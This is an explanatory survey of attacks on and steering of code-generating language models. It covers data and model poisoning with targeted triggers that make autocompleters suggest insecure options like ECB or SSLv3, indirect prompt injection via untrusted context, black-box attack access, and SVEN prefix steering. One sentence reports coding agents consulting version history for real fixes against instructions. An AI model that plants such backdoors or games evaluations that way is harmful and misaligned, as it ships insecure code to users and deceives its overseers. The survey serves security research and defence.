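# Black-box attacks and steering of code-generating language models

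## What a code model receives, and what an attacker may see or change

A code model is a language model that generates program code, either alone or as part of an assistant or agent. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, became generally available in June 2022, and GitHub (2023) describes it as the first such tool to operate at scale. Newer products called coding agents can also read a whole repository, run commands and change files. Much of the code these tools write ends up in working software, so anyone who can influence a code model has a way to affect that software without direct access to it.

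Research on influencing a code model's output includes both attacks and steering. Attacks push the model toward code with security flaws, while steering shifts its output toward any chosen property, including security. Methods also differ in how much access to the model they require. A black-box attack requires only the ability to send queries and read the responses, which is all that the owners of most commercial models allow.

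### How a model completes a program

A model handles text as tokens: words, parts of words, operators, runs of spaces. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until an end marker appears or the length budget runs out. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, write the probability of a whole program x as the product of these steps:

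P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The model computes next-token probabilities from internal vectors called hidden states, or activations. Each hidden state depends on the current token and all earlier hidden states.

Suppose a programmer is writing a function that looks up a customer by name. The model can write code that passes the name to the database as a separate value, which is safe. Or it can write code that inserts the name into the text of the database command. This creates an SQL injection flaw, which lets a visitor run their own commands by typing a specially crafted name. Both versions find the customer, and which one the model writes may depend on a single token. For example, the model might give the safe token a probability of 0.8 and the unsafe one 0.2.

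The choice of token depends on a setting called temperature, written T. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 the unsafe token comes up one time in five. At T = 0.5 it comes up about one time in seventeen, and at T = 0.2 about one time in a thousand. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

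A low temperature therefore helps as long as the safe token is more probable. If a change in the input raises the unsafe token's probability from 0.45 to 0.55, greedy decoding writes the flaw every time. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) intercepted the network traffic of leading assistants and found that these assistants use greedy decoding or very low temperatures to keep their answers consistent. An attack that works once on such an assistant will probably work again.

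Programmers rarely type at the end of a file, so a completion model also has to use the code after the cursor. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, taught models to do this by rearranging training documents. They cut a document at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, put a special marker before each piece, and moved the middle to the end. Models trained on a mixture of rearranged and ordinary documents learned to fill gaps, and they wrote left to right as well as models trained only on ordinary documents. In use, the editor sends the prefix p and the suffix s, and the model generates a middle m until it emits a token marking the join with the suffix. The finished program is p + m + s.

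The method is still in use. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a code model trained this way, with the suffix first because that order performed slightly better. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that general chat models tend to repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it, so the company trains a separate completion model.

### One context, many authors

A code model's context is everything that arrives with a request: the user's code and instructions, other files, comments, and the outputs of tools. According to GitHub, the models fast enough for Copilot in 2023 could process only about 6,000 characters at a time, so its engineers had to choose what to include. Copilot's first version used only the current file. A later version also searched the programmer's other open files for passages resembling the code near the cursor. Tests showed that a very low bar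 for a match gave the best suggestions, and that even a poor match was better than none. The low bar also makes it easy for loosely related text to enter the context, regardless of who wrote it.

Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* lists the current contents of a Copilot prompt: code on both sides of the cursor, the file's name and type, adjacent open tabs, the project's structure and file paths, and the languages and frameworks in use. Agents take in far more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads instruction files, saved memory and the names of external tools into its context before the user types anything, then adds every file it reads. Several of the models it can run on accept a million tokens.

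Assistants then join these pieces into a flat string. Štorek and colleagues found that this string does not record who wrote each piece. All seven major assistants they surveyed gathered context automatically, and none let the user view, limit or log that context. The last finding does not hold for every tool today, because Anthropic documents a command that breaks down the current context by category and shows which instruction files have loaded. These categories still do not identify who wrote the text, and a single file in a shared repository may contain lines from many people.

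*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) formalizes the problem by dividing the context into a region D, which the developer wrote, and a region U of imported files, pasted snippets, retrieved examples, dependency code and the outputs of other tools. The model samples its completion from a distribution conditioned on D and U together. Nothing in the context encodes where a line came from, so an instruction in U can affect the completion as much as one in D unless some outside mechanism separates them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this mixing of data and instructions in one channel, and compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection. The customer lookup above has that flaw, because the database treats a visitor's text as part of a command.

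### Where influence can enter

The context is one of six places where someone can affect the code a model writes or the harm that code does. At two of the others, the attacker acts before the model goes into service. In data poisoning, an attacker adds crafted examples to the training data so that the trained model misbehaves in the way the attacker wants. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights (the numbers that training produced) and passes the altered model on to users. Either method can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

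| Place | Who could reach it | Access it takes | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose public code or web pages a model developer collects; contributors to fine-tuning data | The ability to publish or submit material that enters the training set | In every copy of the trained model, until retraining removes it |
| Weights | The developer; a third party that distributes an altered copy; a customer of a fine-tuning service | Permission to change the model's parameters | As long as people use that copy, sometimes through further fine-tuning |
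| Internal activations | Whoever runs the model | The ability to read or set internal vectors while the model runs | Only while the added vectors are in place |
| The request | The user; a plug-in or proxy between the user and the model | The ability to send queries or alter them on the way | One request, or every request until someone removes the plug-in or proxy |
| Untrusted context | A contributor to a shared repository; a library's author; a forum poster; another tool | The ability to write something that the assistant later includes | Every request that includes the material |
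| Use made of outputs | Whoever builds or configures the surrounding software; outsiders who can exploit its automatic steps | Control or knowledge of what happens to generated text | As long as the automatic step stays in use |

The last column describes the influence on the model, but the damage can last longer than that influence. Once a programmer accepts an insecure function, the flaw stays in the project even if the poisoned file disappears the next day.

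Weights and activations have separate rows because a person can change one without changing the other. The method of He and Vechev steers a model by supplying learned vectors as its initial hidden states, which are normally empty. The weights don't change, so removing the vectors restores the original model. An ordinary customer of a hosted model can't do this because the vectors have to be inserted inside the running system.

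The final row covers a different risk, that software acts on a model's output before a person can review it. In an editor, a person sees a suggestion and can refuse it. NIST notes that other software puts a model's output straight into a web page or a command and executes it with no human supervision. A coding agent works this way much of the time, so hidden text that reaches its context can lead it to take actions as well as write bad code. Assistants may also filter outputs before anyone sees them. Microsoft says that Copilot checks responses for common vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection, and truncates or discards those that fail.

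### Black box, white box and the cases between

White-box access is the ability to read or change a model's weights or internal activations. Someone with this access can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output, and use them to guide the search for an attack. An attacker with black-box access cannot see the weights, gradients or training data, so they try an input, look at the output and try another.

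Definitions of white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks vary slightly. NIST reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls everything between that and black-box "gray-box". By that standard, an attacker who has a model's weights but hasn't seen its training data is gray-box, though most papers on code models would say white-box. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition of black-box, in which the attacker lacks even the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens.

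Services that sell access by the query differ too. Some let customers set the temperature or make chosen tokens more or less likely, and some return the probability of each generated token along with the text. Returned probabilities are a real help to an attacker. Štorek and colleagues use them to compute a confidence score, the average log-probability of the tokens in the output:

confidence = (1 / number of tokens) × Σ log P(token | everything before it)

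If an attacker makes forty small changes to an input, one at a time, and gets the same secure answer each time, the text alone reveals very little. If the interface also returns log-probabilities, the attacker can see which changes made the model less sure of its answer and then combine them. When Štorek and colleagues ran their tests, GPT 4.1 returned log-probabilities and the Claude interface did not, so they had to search without them against Claude. An attacker can partly replace the missing numbers by sending the same input a hundred times and counting the answers, but this requires extra queries.

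An attacker without white-box access to a closed model can also develop an input on a model whose weights are public, then send only the finished input to the closed one. This works if the input transfers, meaning that it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed on.

None of these labels describes how an attack reaches the victim. "Black-box" describes what an attacker knows about the model, and it can make an attack sound easier than it is. The attacker in Štorek and colleagues' study doesn't need the model's weights, but does need permission to commit code to the victim's project and a close enough copy of the victim's setup to test the attack on. Jenko and colleagues' attacker has to get between the editor and the model, for instance through a malicious plug-in. Poisoning public training data may require no access to the finished model, but the poisoned data must be included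 in somebody's training run. For any attack, it helps to consider separately how the attacker found the input and how that input reaches the victim.

### When the user is the attacker, and when the user is the victim

Much public discussion of attacks on language models concerns jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. NIST calls this a direct prompting attack. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf.

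Jenko and colleagues explain why an attacker who targets an unsuspecting programmer is more constrained than a jailbreaker. A jailbreaker can use a prompt of any length, run a compute-heavy search for every request, and ignore what the prompt does to the model's other abilities. Text planted to attack a programmer has to work across requests the attacker can't foresee, without noticeably slowing the assistant or making its ordinary suggestions worse. High success rates for jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence about attacks on programmers.

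A malicious plug-in does not fit neatly into either of NIST's two categories, because it alters the request itself, as a direct attack does, but the user is the victim. For code models, it is usually more useful to classify attacks by who is harmed.

### Naming a weakness and finding it

To measure any of this, nearly all researchers use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of flaws that the American non-profit MITRE has maintained since 2006. It lists nearly a thousand software weaknesses and now also covers hardware. MITRE announced version 5.0 on October 28, 2026 (*News & Events*, 2026). SQL injection is CWE-89, and cross-site scripting, in which a web page passes an outsider's script to its visitors, is CWE-79. A CWE number identifies a type of flaw, while a specific flaw in a specific product gets a CVE number once it is public, according to OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration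 (CWE)*. Test sets for code models often draw on the CWE Top 25, a yearly list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, last updated in December 2025 according to CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

An experiment may produce tens of thousands of completions, too many for people to read, so researchers use a static analyser, a program that looks for weaknesses in code without running it. They usually choose CodeQL, which lets them write a query for one specific flaw. For CWE-89, a query can trace whether text from a visitor reaches a database command without passing through a safeguard.

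Analysers make mistakes, especially when they aren't set up to look for a specific weakness. Experiments on code models have an advantage because each task tests for a weakness chosen beforehand. Jenko and colleagues ran a specialised CodeQL query for each CWE, checked the verdicts by hand and measured 98% accuracy. That figure applies only to their own test set, not to an unfamiliar project, where the flaw could be of any kind, including a missing safety check.

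### Vulnerability rate, pass@k and the pass ratio

The vulnerability rate is the share of sampled completions that contain the weakness being tested for. Jenko and colleagues, whose paper introduced a query-only attack called INSEC, define it for a completion engine G over a set of security-critical tasks:

vulRate(G) = average over tasks (p, s) of the share of completions m from G(p, s) for which the analyser flags p + m + s

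Their tasks all allow both a secure and an insecure answer, like the customer lookup, and the choice of tasks greatly affects the measured vulnerability rate. He and Vechev tested a 2.7-billion-parameter model on scenarios built around known weaknesses, and it wrote secure code 59.1% of the time, so about 41% was insecure without any attack. Munir and colleagues gave ten models ordinary Python tasks and flagged between 1.7% and 5.1% of the results as vulnerable. The models and detectors also differed, but a gap that wide is a good reason not to compare vulnerability rates across papers. It is more useful to compare the same model with and without the attack, on the same tasks.

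For functional correctness the standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes the unit tests, which are small checks that run a program and compare its results with the right ones. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems. The crude way is to draw k samples per problem and see whether any passes, but the result jumps around from one run to the next. They drew n samples instead, with n larger than k, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

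pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain only failures, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one success.

For example, if 3 of 10 samples for a problem pass, the formula gives pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of samples, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

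Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@5 directly from the observed pass rate gives a biased estimate. If 30% of samples pass, this method puts the probability that five samples all fail at 0.7⁵, which makes pass@5 about 0.83. It treats the observed 30% as the true rate, and because the curve (1 − p)ᵏ bends upward, errors in the observed rate lower the estimate on average. The counting formula avoids this bias because any k of the n independent samples are themselves a fair draw of k.

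Scores depend heavily on k. Chen and colleagues' model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. In one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied guesses help only when there are many tries. A programmer using autocomplete typically sees one suggestion, so pass@1 is the relevant figure for judging whether an attack would go unnoticed.

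The pass ratio compares the engine under attack, G′, with the original:

passRatio@k = pass@k(G′) / pass@k(G)

A ratio near 1 means that the attack barely changed ordinary performance. The ratio also depends on k. Suppose that 6 of 10 samples pass before an attack and 3 of 10 pass after it. At k = 1, the ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.50, a drop that a programmer would notice. At k = 5, the original model scores 1, because only four samples fail and any group of five must include one that passes. The ratio is then 0.92, which makes the same damage look mild.

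### Why the vulnerability rate needs a companion

Consider two hypothetical attacks on an assistant that normally gives insecure answers to 20% of security-critical tasks and passes 60% of ordinary ones at the first try. Both raise the vulnerability rate to 70%. The first lowers pass@1 from 0.60 to 0.57, a pass ratio of 0.95, while the second lowers it to 0.12, a ratio of 0.20. The second attack is less dangerous because it mostly breaks the assistant, and the programmer will switch it off before much of its code ships. More generally, He and Vechev argue that security control has little practical value without functional correctness, because users will notice the decline and abandon the tool.

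Vulnerability counts can also be misleading. A static analyser doesn't run the code, so it can flag a fragment that would crash on its first line. An attack that makes the model write broken code can therefore have a high vulnerability rate even if nobody could exploit the resulting programs. The opposite error can make a defence look effective, since a model that answers every request with an empty function has a vulnerability rate of zero.

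Reporting the pass ratio deals with most of this, but it doesn't always show whether the insecure programs themselves work. Jenko and colleagues measure vulnerability on one set of tasks and correctness on another, so their correctness figure shows only that the assistant still works in general. Munir and colleagues reviewed each completion to confirm that it carried out the requested task, and ran a subset. Štorek and colleagues use the strictest test of the three. When they measure injected vulnerabilities, they count an attack as successful only if the same program passes every functional test and fails at least one security test.

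## 2020 to 2022: Poisoned autocompletion and the first measures of insecure suggestions

Before GitHub Copilot existed, researchers showed for the first time that an outsider could change what a code model suggests to other people. By 2020, products such as Deep TabNine and Microsoft's IntelliCode ranked completions with language models trained on public repositories. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) asked whether someone could alter the ranking by contributing files to those repositories. Earlier attacks on code models required the attacker to edit the program the model was reading, but this attack works on programs the attacker never sees.

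### How a training file changes a suggestion

The attacker first picks an insecure option that a programmer might plausibly accept, which Schuster and colleagues call the bait. They tested three:

- ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of a message separately. Identical blocks come out identical, so an eavesdropper can see patterns in the message.
- SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections. Someone positioned between the two computers can steal passwords and other secrets.
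- A low iteration count in password-based encryption. A program turns a password into a key by hashing it many times, and the usual advice was at least 1,000. A lower count makes it cheaper to guess passwords.

In each case the programmer has to fill in one value, and the code still runs if that value is wrong. The trigger is the surrounding code, such as a half-written call to an encryption library. The victim types the trigger during normal work, so the attacker doesn't have to change the victim's files.

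Training adjusts a model's weights to make each next token in the training files more probable. If enough files contain an encryption call followed by ECB, the model learns to predict ECB there. The files must look like valid code, but they don't need to run.

The attacker can also aim at one victim. Files from the same repository or developer often share some text, such as a copyright line, an author's name or the import of an in-house module. Schuster and colleagues made one set of training files in which this text appears and ECB follows the encryption call, and another set without the text in which a secure mode follows. The model then learns two different probabilities:

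P(ECB | encryption call, target's text) → high

P(ECB | encryption call, no such text) → low

Such identifying text is fairly easy to find. In half of the test repositories with more than ten files, three features were enough to cover over half the files, even with comments excluded.

As a side effect, the second set of files can make the poisoned model look safer than the original when it is tested on projects other than the target. In one case study, the target was Remi, a library for building web interfaces. After the attack, the model's average confidence in SSLv3 rose from 6.0% to 98.2% in Remi's code but fell from 12.4% to 0.7% in other projects.

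### Changing the data or changing the weights

Schuster and colleagues tested both data poisoning and model poisoning on code autocompleters. Data poisoning requires a repository that the model's developer will collect for training. At the time, a Python project needed about 600 stars, GitHub's popularity votes, to rank among the top 5,000, and attackers can buy stars. Model poisoning, which here meant training the model further on the same kind of poisoned files, requires control over part of the model's supply chain, such as the plug-in that contains it or the server that trains it. Neither attacker needs to know the model's exact architecture or send it any input once it is in use.

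The experiments used two models, Pythia and GPT-2. Pythia, the design behind an IntelliCode extension, processes code as a tree of program elements and predicts only attributes, such as the name of an encryption mode. GPT-2, a general language model with over 100 million parameters, processes code as text. Both models were trained on 2,800 popular Python repositories. Most attacks used between 800 and 2,400 poisoned files, but the targeted data-poisoning attacks on GPT-2 needed 6,000.

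The table gives the share of cases in which GPT-2's top suggestion was the insecure one. Before poisoning, every share was below 4%.

| Attack on GPT-2 | Where measured | ECB | SSLv3 | Low iteration count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning, untargeted | All repositories | 100.0% | 93.0% | 100.0% |
| Data poisoning, untargeted | All repositories | 100.0% | 90.5% | 77.4% |
| Model poisoning, targeted | Targeted repositories | 73.6% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
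| Model poisoning, targeted | Other repositories | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Data poisoning, targeted | Targeted repositories | 49.5% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Data poisoning, targeted | Other repositories | 22.0% | 25.0% | 25.4% |

The study's best-known result, a rise from 0% to 73% for ECB in a targeted repository, required access to the model's weights. An attacker who could only contribute training data did about as well as one with the weights when attacking all users, at least for ECB and SSLv3, but much worse when targeting one victim. In those targeted attacks, the insecure suggestion appeared about half the time for the victim and in more than a fifth of cases elsewhere, which gives other people a chance to notice it.

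Results on Pythia were less predictable. Untargeted model poisoning made SSLv3 the top suggestion in 92.7% of cases but ECB in only 0.1%. So the same attack can fail on a different model, and an attacker who can't query the finished product won't know whether it did.

The attacks barely reduced accuracy on ordinary code. GPT-2's top five suggestions included the programmer's actual choice 92.7% of the time before the attack and usually about 92% of the time after model poisoning. Data poisoning caused no measurable loss.

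The tests were somewhat favourable to the attacker. Schuster and colleagues mostly inserted the security-sensitive lines into existing files, and for the targeted attacks they used the same files to find the identifying text and to measure success. For ECB and SSLv3 they also used static analysis to cut the list of candidates, as a real autocompleter would, leaving only a handful of alternatives to ECB. The training set was also tiny by later standards, and poisoning research from 2023 onward examined whether a few thousand files could matter in a much larger one.

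### Why the defences disappointed

Two of the defences that Schuster and colleagues tried look for poisoned files in the training data. Activation clustering sorts files into two groups by their hidden states in the model, in the hope that one group contains the poisoned files. The spectral-signature method scores each file by how far its hidden states stand out along the direction in which the files' hidden states vary most. Both methods need examples of poisoned files, so the researchers gave the defender the attacker's poisoned files.

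Even so, both defenses performed poorly. Against the untargeted SSLv3 attack on GPT-2, clustering caught 75% of the poisoned files but also flagged 45% of the clean ones. The share of clean files wrongly flagged ranged from 34% to 88% for clustering and from 18% to 90% for spectral signatures.

A simpler filter that searches for a particular bait works only if the defender knows which bait to look for. Searching for text that identifies a particular repository should work, but someone would have to do it separately for every possible victim. Schuster and colleagues also note that an attacker could vary the files to avoid filters based on the files' most obvious traits.

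The third defence, fine-pruning, repairs the model instead of the data. It removes hidden units that are mostly inactive, then trains the model further on a small set of trusted code. On GPT-2, ECB's share of top suggestions in targeted repositories fell from 73.6% to zero. On Pythia, SSLv3's share fell from 92.7% to 37.7% after the untargeted attack. The objection was that fine-pruning lowered accuracy by one to two and a half percentage points for GPT-2 and four to seven for Pythia, which was usually more than the attack itself had. "Largely ineffective" fairly describes the two detection methods. Whether it describes fine-pruning depends on how much accuracy a vendor would give up, and a vendor that knew its model was poisoned might well accept the loss.

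### What Copilot wrote with no attacker

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic measurement of how often a code model writes insecure code when nobody has tampered with it. They tested the preview version of Copilot. They wrote 89 incomplete programs, each with a gap that a naive programmer might fill with a particular weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. After discarding duplicates and code that would not compile, they had 1,689 programs. They checked each one, with CodeQL or by hand, only for the weakness it was meant to test. About 40% of the programs had that weakness, as did 39% of Copilot's top suggestions.

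The main part of the study covered 18 of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2021 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, with three scenarios for each. Overall, 44% of programs were vulnerable, including 50% of those in C and 38% of those in Python. The rate varied widely by weakness. In the cross-site scripting scenarios, 19% of programs were vulnerable, compared with 60% in scenarios where a program must restrict users to a permitted directory. In the null pointer scenarios, where C code must check that memory allocation succeeded, 58 of 66 programs were vulnerable.

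Pearce and colleagues picked situations in which a mistake was easy to make, so their 40% is not the share of all Copilot's code that is insecure, though people often quote it that way. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites another analysis that found certain weaknesses in about 2% of Copilot's answers to the ordinary programming problems in HumanEval. In the study that produced the 40%, Pearce and colleagues did not check whether the programs did what the prompt asked or whether an attacker could exploit the flaws, and they had no human comparison group. Their count was conservative, though, because they counted an unfinished database command as safe although it was clearly heading toward SQL injection.

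The most interesting part for later research is a smaller experiment on SQL injection. Pearce and colleagues took one scenario, in which 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable, and changed one thing at a time. Most changes had modest effects. Adding a comment that said someone had fixed an injection flaw raised the number of vulnerable completions to 12 of 25, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. Code elsewhere in the file had a much larger effect. When they added a separate database function, 17 of 18 completions were vulnerable if that function was insecure, and none of 18 if it was secure. A model trained to continue code in the style of what came before will reproduce insecure patterns as well as secure ones, and steering it this way requires no access to its training data or weights.

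According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), a 2023 replication found that the share of insecure suggestions from Copilot had dropped from 36.54% to 27.25%.

### Do people ship what the model suggests?

A programmer can reject or repair an insecure suggestion. Two experiments from 2022 compared people working with and without an assistant, and the results seem to conflict.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, up to two hours for short security-related tasks. All of them could search the web, and 33 could also query an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. The other 14 were the control group. On four of the five tasks analysed, the group with the assistant wrote secure code less often. The clearest gap was in encrypting and decrypting a string, where about half of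 the assisted group gave insecure answers, compared with 14% of the control group (p = 0.017). The assisted group also rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's headline claim. According to the paper's text, 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group wrote code with injection flaws on the SQL task, a significant difference. But the paper's results table puts the control group at 21%, or three people instead of one, and with that figure the difference could easily be due to chance. In regressions by Perry and colleagues that controlled for experience, security training and student status, the assistant's effect did not pass the corrected significance threshold on any single task, and with all tasks pooled it just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.056). The direction of the effect is fairly consistent,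 but the control group had only 14 people.

Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Half of them saw inline suggestions from a smaller Codex model. Three researchers then read every submission, without knowing which group it came from, and counted the weaknesses. The statistical question was also different. Instead of asking whether the assistant made code worse, Sandoval and colleagues tested whether they could rule out its being more than 10% worse. If μ₁ is the average number of severe weaknesses per line with the assistant and μ₀ the average without it, they tried to reject the hypothesis that

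μ₁ > 1.10 × μ₀

*Lost at C* rejected the hypothesis that the assisted group's bug rate was at least 10% higher for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to reject it for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06), even though the assisted group's average there was up to 22% lower. The 10% is a tolerance chosen in advance, although *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* summarises it as a finding of 10% more bugs.

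Assisted students wrote longer programs, which lowers their count of severe weaknesses per line. Per compiling function, they had 2.21 severe weaknesses against 2.09 for the control group, so their small advantage per line becomes a small disadvantage. The groups were close on both measures. Suggestions accounted for 34% of the assisted group's code and 36% of its bugs, so the model's code was about as buggy as the students' own.

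The tasks probably explain much of the apparent conflict. Several of Perry and colleagues' tasks depend on one decision, such as which cipher or library to use, and Schuster and colleagues attacked the same kinds of decisions. Someone who searches the web may find a warning about the bad choice, while someone who pastes in a working answer may never learn that there was a choice. Sandoval and colleagues' C assignment required constant care with memory, and students without the assistant already made about two severe mistakes per function, so the assistant had less room to make things worse. Perry and colleagues' own C task showed no large difference in security either. Their two-hour limit may have added to the gap between the studies, since Sandoval and colleagues' students had two weeks and a set of tests to run.

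Both studies include some results that favor an attacker. In Perry and colleagues' study, participants who submitted insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who submitted secure ones. Sandoval and colleagues traced one common memory error and found that the students who accepted the most suggestions containing it also had the most copies of it in their finished files.

### The baseline in 2026

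The models in these studies are long obsolete. The closest recent equivalent of the Copilot study comes from Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Veracode gives a model a function to complete that could be written securely or insecurely, then runs a static analyser on the result. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that 45% of tasks ended in insecure code, across more than 150 models. In the summer 2026 edition, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, the average pass rate was 56%, with GPT-5.5 at 68% and six of the 11 new models between 50% and 53%. The tasks differ from Pearce and colleagues', so the similarity to their 40% means little. Comparing Veracode's own editions is more informative, and its average has barely changed between them, while nearly all the code is now free of syntax errors.

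*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) measures correctness and security by running the code instead of scanning it. A model writes the whole server side of a web application, which then has to pass functional tests and withstand exploits written by experts. The 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. In early 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, produced a working application in 61% of tasks and a working, secure one in 37%. *SecPI* (2026) points out that some of the failures may come from the benchmark's unusual format.

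*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) includes a newer run on the 28 applications in a single framework, FastAPI. With no security guidance in the prompt, 26 applications worked and 17 of those resisted every exploit, so 61% of all tasks were both correct and secure, a large improvement on 37%. Nearly all of the improvement came from more applications working, since 65% of the working applications were secure, compared with about 61% for o3-mini. The comparison is rough because 28 tasks are few and FastAPI is popular, and Vero and colleagues found that models did worse in less popular frameworks.

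Coding agents do even worse on a harder test. The *Agent Security League*, a leaderboard run by the software security company Endor Labs, uses 200 tasks from SusVibes, a benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University that covers 77 classes of vulnerability. As of May 30, 2026, the best entry was the coding tool Cursor running GPT-5.5, which produced working code in 84.9% of tasks and secure code in 24.0%. Uvik's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* reports later results from the leaderboard, with Cursor and Claude Fable 5 in first place at 29.0% and a median of 14.8%. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* describes agents that looked up the real fixes in a project's version history, against instructions, until the company added a check to catch them.

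## 2023: Steering with the weights and probing without them

Pearce and colleagues' Copilot experiments suggested that a code model can finish the same program securely or insecurely, depending on chance and on the surrounding code. Two papers built on this finding in early 2023. He and Vechev trained SVEN, a small add-on for models with public weights that makes a model write secure code more or less often, as its user chooses. In *CodeLMSec Benchmark*, Hajipour, Hassler and colleagues (2023) searched, using only queries, for prompts that a model already answers with insecure code.

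### Controlled generation

An ordinary model draws a program x from a distribution P(x), and the share of secure programs depends on whatever its training data happened to contain. In what He and Vechev call controlled code generation, the user also supplies a property c, either "secure" or "vulnerable", and the model draws from

P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | x₁, c) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

The programmer's prompt stays the same. In the customer lookup, setting c to "secure" should raise the probability of the token that begins the safe database call, and setting it to "vulnerable" should lower it.

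To supply c in words, He and Vechev put a comment above the code stating that what follows is secure, or that it is vulnerable. The comment gave them no control over security. Fine-tuning the whole model on programs labelled with these comments gave no control either, and it ruined the model's ability to write working code.

SVEN instead supplies c as a prefix, a short sequence of vectors with the same shape as the model's hidden states. It has one prefix for each value of c, and the model starts from that prefix. For the 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, an open model from Salesforce, the prefix is eight tokens long and has about 2.5 million numbers, or 0.094% of the model's parameter count. Each hidden state depends on all the earlier ones, so the prefix affects every token the model writes. A prefix can also express things that no comment can, because its vectors can take any value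 and aren't limited to the fixed list of token vectors that represent words.

Training updates only the prefix and leaves the model's weights frozen. The method is still white-box because these updates require gradients computed through the whole model.

### Learning from security fixes

Training requires pairs of programs that differ in security and little else. He and Vechev got them from GitHub commits that fix vulnerabilities, treating the version before the commit as vulnerable and the version after it as secure. Existing collections of such commits are noisy because programmers often tidy up unrelated code in the same commit. Manual checks left 803 pairs in Python and C/C++, covering nine weaknesses from MITRE's list of the most dangerous ones. Training on the uncurated collection, which had 19 times as many pairs, gave worse security control and worse correctness.

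A typical fix changes very little code. In one training example, a Python function returns the content of a web page, and the fix passes that content through an escaping function so that a browser shows an outsider's script as text instead of running it. The function's name and structure are the same in both versions, so they contain no information about security. If the secure prefix were trained to reproduce the whole function, it would mostly learn to imitate neutral code from a few hundred commits, and the model could lose skills it had gained from a far larger training set.

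He and Vechev therefore give each token a mask value mₜ, which is 1 if the fix changed that token and 0 if it didn't. Two loss terms, which training tries to make small, apply to the changed tokens. The conditional language-modelling loss raises the probability of the changed code under the matching prefix:

L_LM = −Σ mₜ × log P(xₜ | earlier tokens, c)

The contrastive loss compares the two prefixes on the same token:

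L_CT = −Σ mₜ × log [ P(xₜ | earlier tokens, c) / ( P(xₜ | earlier tokens, c) + P(xₜ | earlier tokens, not c) ) ]

Suppose the token that begins the escaping call has a probability of 0.8 under both the secure and the vulnerable prefix. The first loss is already low, at 0.22, but the contrastive loss is 0.69 because the two probabilities are the same. If the probability under the vulnerable prefix falls to 0.1, the first loss stays at 0.22 and the contrastive loss drops to 0.12. The contrastive loss therefore trains the two prefixes to produce different probabilities.

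The third term applies only to the unchanged tokens:

L_KL = Σ (1 − mₜ) × KL( P(· | earlier tokens, c) ‖ P(· | earlier tokens) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. This term penalises changes that the prefix makes to the original model's predictions in code unrelated to the fix.

The total is a weighted sum. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model it is

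L = L_LM + 4 × L_CT + 1.6 × L_KL

He and Vechev chose the weights by experiment to balance security against working code. With a contrastive weight above 4, the model still wrote secure code, but much less of it worked. With a KL weight above 1.6, the prefix was too constrained to control security.

Comparing programs character by character gives the most precise mask, but many fixes only add characters. In those cases, nothing in the vulnerable version counts as changed, so the vulnerable prefix has nothing to learn from. The mask therefore marks changed characters in secure programs and whole changed lines in vulnerable ones. This combination worked better than using any single level of detail for both, and training without a mask worked worst.

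### What the prefixes changed

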